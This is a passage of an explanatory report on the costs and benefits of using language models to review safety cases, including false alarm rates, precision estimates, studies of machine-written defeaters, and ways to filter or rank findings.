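Because this case has 19 sound steps for every flawed one, a false alarm rate of 10% would produce about two false alarms for each flawed step. The winning detector in the Reddit competition wrongly flagged 17% of sound arguments. At that rate, checking the false alarms in this case would take about 16 hours.

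The tool breaks even when the reading time it saves the expert equals the time the expert spends checking its findings. Let f be the false alarm rate and s the minutes of reading time saved per step.

```
300 × s = 20 × (12 + 285 × f)
      s = 0.8 + 19 × f
```

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | Time on false alarms | Time on all findings | Saving needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
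| 10% | 28.5 | 30% | 9.5 hours | 13.5 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 5% | 14.3 | 46% | 4.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| 2% | 5.7 | 68% | 1.9 hours | 5.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The 4.5-day review of CERN's collider case took about 4.3 minutes per element. An element is not quite the same as an inference step, but this is roughly the normal pace. At that pace, to break even with a 10% false alarm rate, the expert would have to cut their reading time per step by 63%, which would mean skimming. With a 2% rate, they would have to cut it by 28%.

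If the expert reads as carefully as before, the tool saves no time and is worthwhile only if it finds flaws that the expert missed. The natural comparison is therefore with a second expert. Suppose the first expert finds 9 of the 15 flaws. A second, equally good expert who works independently would find 3.6 of the remaining 6 in about 21 hours, or one every 5.9 hours. If the model is also independent, it would find 4.8 of those 6 in 13.5 hours of checking, or one every 2.8 hours, even with a 10% false alarm rate.

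The advantage disappears if the model tends to miss the same flaws as people. If it finds only 2 of the remaining 6 flaws, each takes almost 7 hours, and the second expert is the better choice. Researchers therefore need to measure which flaws a model finds that human reviewers miss, as well as how many it finds on its own.

### Where false alarms come from

The 20-minute average conceals large differences between kinds of false alarm. The examples below are invented criticisms of the delivery van's safety case.

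| Cause | Example | How the expert can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "G7 has no evidence" | Notice that the case has no G7 |
| A document the model did not have | "The settings check does not say which settings it covered" | Open the report and find the list |
| A generic doubt | "An unforeseen factor could make the braking system fail" | Notice that it applies to any machine |
| A true but trivial remark | "The case uses both 'track test' and 'stopping test'" | Decide that nobody would misunderstand |

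An expert can reject a criticism of a nonexistent goal in seconds. Rejecting the objection about the settings check could take an hour if the report is one of several hundred supporting documents and the list is in an appendix. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, this kind of false alarm was common enough to lower the usefulness ratings for a whole review stage.

Generic doubts are quick to recognize but hard to disprove. Viger, a researcher at the University of Toronto, contrasts two criticisms of an assurance case for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The first is that an unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims. The second is that the case does not consider incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives under a particular numbered claim may be incomplete. No investigation could settle the first criticism, but an engineer can investigate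 the second and either add a test or explain why the existing tests are enough.

Whether a remark is trivial depends on the purpose of the review. An editor preparing the van's safety case for publication would want to know about the inconsistent wording, while an assessor looking for weak inferences would not. A developer can prevent some of these false alarms by telling the model which kinds of flaw to report.

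### What practitioners did with machine-written criticisms

The nearest field evidence comes from the 2024 study by Viger and six co-authors, in which a model wrote 171 defeaters for the cruise control and collider cases. The developers of those cases confirmed that 25% were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. If only these count as correct, precision was 25%, and an expert taking 20 minutes per defeater would spend 80 minutes for each confirmed doubt.

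In 2025, Viger presented the work again and reported that three reviewers had assessed the 171 defeaters. About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why. Only about 5% contained hallucinations that nobody could repair, such as a completely irrelevant or incoherent objection.

These percentages suggest that hallucinations were not the main problem. Removing the worst 5% of defeaters without losing any confirmed doubts would have raised precision from 25% to only about 26%. Keeping only the fully concrete defeaters could have raised it to 48% at most, and only if they included every confirmed doubt. The published summaries do not show whether they did. Many of the rejected defeaters must have been coherent but too vague, already answered or not important enough.

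In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the model while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of its defeaters to their cases and found the defeaters clear, concise and easy to review. Checking each one may therefore have taken well under 20 minutes. At 5 minutes each, the 28.5 false alarms in the invented example would take 2.4 hours to check instead of 9.5.

The 32% does not measure precision in reviewing finished safety cases, because someone still writing a case may add a defeater that raises a useful question, even if the system has no problem. A practitioner might also reject a valid defeater because the case already covers it. The trial does show that people and the model each contributed defeaters the other had missed.

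Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, who co-wrote the paper, have a commercial interest in the method because they work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since added defeater generation to Socrates, its software for writing assurance cases. But the team published its ratings, so other researchers can check them.

### Whether false doubt is harmless

In a talk, Viger argues that a wrong defeater does not make a system less safe. Viger compares it with a model telling an engineer that a car's automatic braking works at night because of infrared sensors, which the car does not have. An engineer who believed this would have false confidence in the car. A made-up defeater creates false doubt instead, which Viger expects to cause excessive caution at worst. An engineer also has to review each defeater before it affects the case.

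This argument is convincing for a single finding that an engineer has time to check, but less so for a long list and a deadline. Suppose the expert in the invented example has 8 hours and checks the findings in an order that mixes true and false ones evenly. With a 10% false alarm rate, the expert gets through 24 of about 40 findings and confirms about 7 of the 12 flaws that the model found. With a 2% rate, the expert could check everything in under 6 hours and confirm all 12. Although the extra false alarms don't make the system look safer, they would leave about 5 real flaws in the safety case.

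Repeated false alarms may also make people check later findings less carefully. An expert who has just rejected ten objections has reason to doubt the eleventh, and may spend two minutes on it instead of twenty.

A short list of findings may mislead the expert into thinking that the rest of the case is sound. Yu and colleagues warn about this overreliance, called automation bias. The absence of a finding should reassure the expert less when the model has low recall for that kind of flaw. In the experiment with medical notes, one method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. Suppose a model had the same rates on a safety case in which 5% of the steps lacked necessary context. A step that the model didn't flag would still have a 3.9% chance of lacking context, so the review would provide almost no reassurance.

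Excessive caution can also cause harm. If the van's engineers believed an unfounded criticism of their night tests and disabled emergency braking for night driving, pedestrians would lose protection that worked.

Graydon and Lehman worry that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip. They also question how much effort it would save, since a tool that reduces typing still leaves people with the hard part. This second objection is stronger against tools that write safety arguments than against tools that review them. Searching for flaws is a large part of an expert's work, and a good reviewing tool can do that searching, but the expert still has to decide whether each flaw it reports is real.

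Viger's argument therefore depends on how people use the tool. Viger recommends it as a supplement to human work, and the practitioners found it especially useful as a sanity check after a first human review. An expert who has already read the whole case has less reason to treat a short list of flagged flaws as proof that the case is sound. If the expert reads only the steps that the model flags, flaws elsewhere can go unnoticed, leading to the false confidence that Viger wanted to avoid.

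### Making each finding easier to check

Developers can require the model to give the label of the element it is criticizing and quote the exact words. An ordinary program can then search the safety case for the label and the quotation, and reject any finding that matches nothing. This would catch one kind of hallucination that Yu and colleagues report, in which models referred to elements that were not in the case. It would not catch Gemini's false alarm about the pump, because both goals labelled G3 exist.

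Asking for a location should also discourage generic doubts. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to pinpoint a specific problem, and the team lists this failure only for that prompt. The longer prompts required an element label for every issue, but they also added detailed steps, so the label requirement may not fully explain the difference. Nobody has tested the effect of requiring a quotation in a safety case review.

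Strict rules about format can remove good findings. One defeater that Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed was that nobody has analysed how the radar and machine learning part of the cruise control system works internally, so engineers may be unable to predict or prevent its failures. This defeater scored 0 for identifying where the problem is, because it did not refer to a specific claim, but 2 for explaining why the problem matters. A program that deleted every finding without a location would have deleted it. The program could instead ask the model to add the claim's label, and delete the finding only if the model cannot.

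The quotation rule needs an exception for missing context because the model cannot quote words that are absent. For the van, it could quote G1, the claim about the risk to pedestrians, and name the missing item, such as a speed range. Without this exception, the rule would suppress reports of the kind of flaw that is already hardest for models to detect.

The most direct way to prevent false alarms about documents the model hasn't seen is to give it those documents. This could also improve recall, since a model that has the van's simulation report can confirm that the engineers supplied the pedestrians' positions. But with hundreds of extra documents, the model also has more to misread, and no study of safety case review has compared the same model with and without the cited evidence.

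If the documents are too confidential to share, the model can list its questions about them separately. Suppose 10 of the 28.5 false alarms concern documents the model hasn't seen, and an engineer who knows those documents can answer each question in 2 minutes. The separate list would save 3 hours. Telling the model to ignore missing documents would save slightly more time, but it would also remove the questions that lead to real flaws.

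### Repeating the review

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a developer could repeat the review five times and keep only the findings that recur. Yu and colleagues used five runs but did not test this way of filtering findings.

How well this would work depends on why the model makes mistakes. If its mistakes are random, the same false alarm will rarely appear three times. But if some feature of a step consistently triggers the mistake, the false alarm will appear in every run. The table gives results for the invented example under both assumptions.

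| Findings kept | Random mistakes: flaws found | Random mistakes: false alarms | Persistent mistakes: flaws found | Persistent mistakes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All findings from one run | 12 | 28.5 | 12 | 28.5 |
| Those in at least 3 of 5 runs | 14.1 | 2.4 | 12 | 19.1 |
| Those in all 5 runs | 4.9 | almost 0 | 9.2 | 19 |

If the model's mistakes are random, each run has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a 10% chance of criticizing each sound step. Keeping only the findings that appear in at least three runs improves both recall and precision. If the mistakes are persistent, the model always finds 9 of the flaws and finds each of the other 6 half the time. It also criticizes the same 19 sound steps in every run, plus an average of 9.5 others that vary from run to run.

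In the persistent case, the three-run rule raises precision from 30% to 39%, but requiring all five runs lowers it to 33%. The stricter rule discards flaws that the model finds only sometimes but keeps all 19 recurring false alarms. Real models probably fall between these extremes. In the tests of medical prediction programs, all three runs on each program gave the same result for the planted flaw, which suggests that at least some behaviour is persistent.

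Developers also need a way to decide whether two findings are the same. "The sample is too small" and "3,000 trials cannot support this limit" are the same objection to the van's failure rate, but a program that compares only the wording could treat them as separate findings and delete both.

### Using a second model as a filter

A second model could check each finding against the safety case and reject those that seem wrong. Suppose it removes 70% of the false alarms in the invented example but also 10% of the true findings.

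```
true findings kept = 0.90 × 12   = 10.8
false alarms kept  = 0.30 × 28.5 ≈ 8.6
precision          = 10.8 / (10.8 + 8.6) ≈ 56%
checking time      = 19.4 × 20 minutes ≈ 6.5 hours
```

The filter saves the expert about 7 hours but discards 1.2 real flaws. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the expert has. An expert with only 8 hours would confirm about 7 flaws without the filter and 10.8 with it.

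An expert with enough time to check every finding may do better without the filter. At 4.3 minutes per step, the expert could use the 7 hours saved by the filter to read 99 of the steps that no longer have a finding. These steps would contain about 1.5 flaws, and an expert who finds 60% of flaws would catch 0.9 of them, slightly fewer than the 1.2 that the filter removed.

No study has measured these rates for a filter on safety case findings. On everyday arguments, training on paired examples cut a small model's false alarms by 58%. The filter's prompt probably matters too, because a model that has to object to every finding might reject good ones. It would be safer to ask the second model to choose between "sound" and "unsound" and give a reason for either answer.

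Rohlinger and colleagues propose a trained quality classifier that could serve as another filter, but in one test it gave the top score to nearly all the reasons it graded, so it would have removed very few. Some of the measurements behind it may be more useful separately. One estimates how novel a new defeater is by comparing its wording with that of existing defeaters, which could help group repeated objections so that an expert checks each only once. Another compares the defeater's wording with that of the element it criticizes. This is riskier as a filter, because a generic doubt that repeats the claim's words would score well, while a good finding about rain might score badly if the claim never mentions weather.

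### Ranking findings by consequence

Ranking changes the order in which the expert sees the findings but does not delete any. If a third of the 40 or so findings concern hazards that could kill someone, the expert could check those in about four and a half hours and leave the ones about minor injuries for later. Recall falls only if the expert stops before the end of the list, and the flaws missed are then those with the mildest expected consequences.

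The ranking should come from the developer's hazard analysis where possible, because models may be poor judges of severity. The four models that Yu and colleagues tested agreed with each other no more than they would by chance on how flawed each safety case was. A program can follow the links up from the criticized element to the hazard it concerns, and use the severity that engineers gave that hazard.

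This method can underestimate the importance of findings about assumptions and shared evidence. In the press example, every branch depends on the assumption that the developers have identified all credible hazards, but that assumption does not belong to any single hazard. The program should therefore also count how many claims rely on the criticized element.

### Weighing the risks and benefits before using a tool

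In 2025, Diemert and colleagues published a method for deciding whether the benefits of a particular use of a language model in assurance work outweigh its risks. Viger, who worked with Diemert, calls this method the bow-tie framework. According to Yu and colleagues, the paper also reviews earlier research, identifies four common uses, and proposes seven new ones.

Bow-tie diagrams are common in safety engineering. An unwanted event goes in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add barriers on both sides, some to prevent the event and others to limit the damage. Applied to false alarms, a simple version might look like this:

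```
CAUSE             PREVENTION                         LIMIT DAMAGE      CONSEQUENCE
Missing report    Supply the report   \           /  Rank findings     Real flaw goes

\         /                     unchecked
Duplicate label   Run syntax checker  -- A false --

/  alarm  \
Generic prompt    Require a location  /           \  Check evidence    Needless change

before changing   to the system

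the system
```

The diagram makes it easier to see which causes have no barrier, but it does not show how well each barrier works. A developer would still need figures such as the false alarm rate and the time per finding. They would also need to estimate the benefits, for example by counting the extra flaws the tool finds after a normal human review.

*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) analyzes the risks with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for accidents caused by poor control and interaction as well as by broken parts. In a safety case review, STPA would cover the engineer's decisions as well as the model's output. An engineer might accept a false criticism, reject a true one, or approve the case before checking the whole list. The paper proposes validation practices and training for engineers, but their effectiveness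 is untested.

A developer who uses the bow-tie method to analyse false alarms should draw a second diagram with a missed flaw as the central event, because some barriers against false alarms can cause missed flaws. These include deleting findings that lack a location, keeping only findings that recur, and filtering findings with a second model. Supplying the cited documents could be a barrier in both diagrams.
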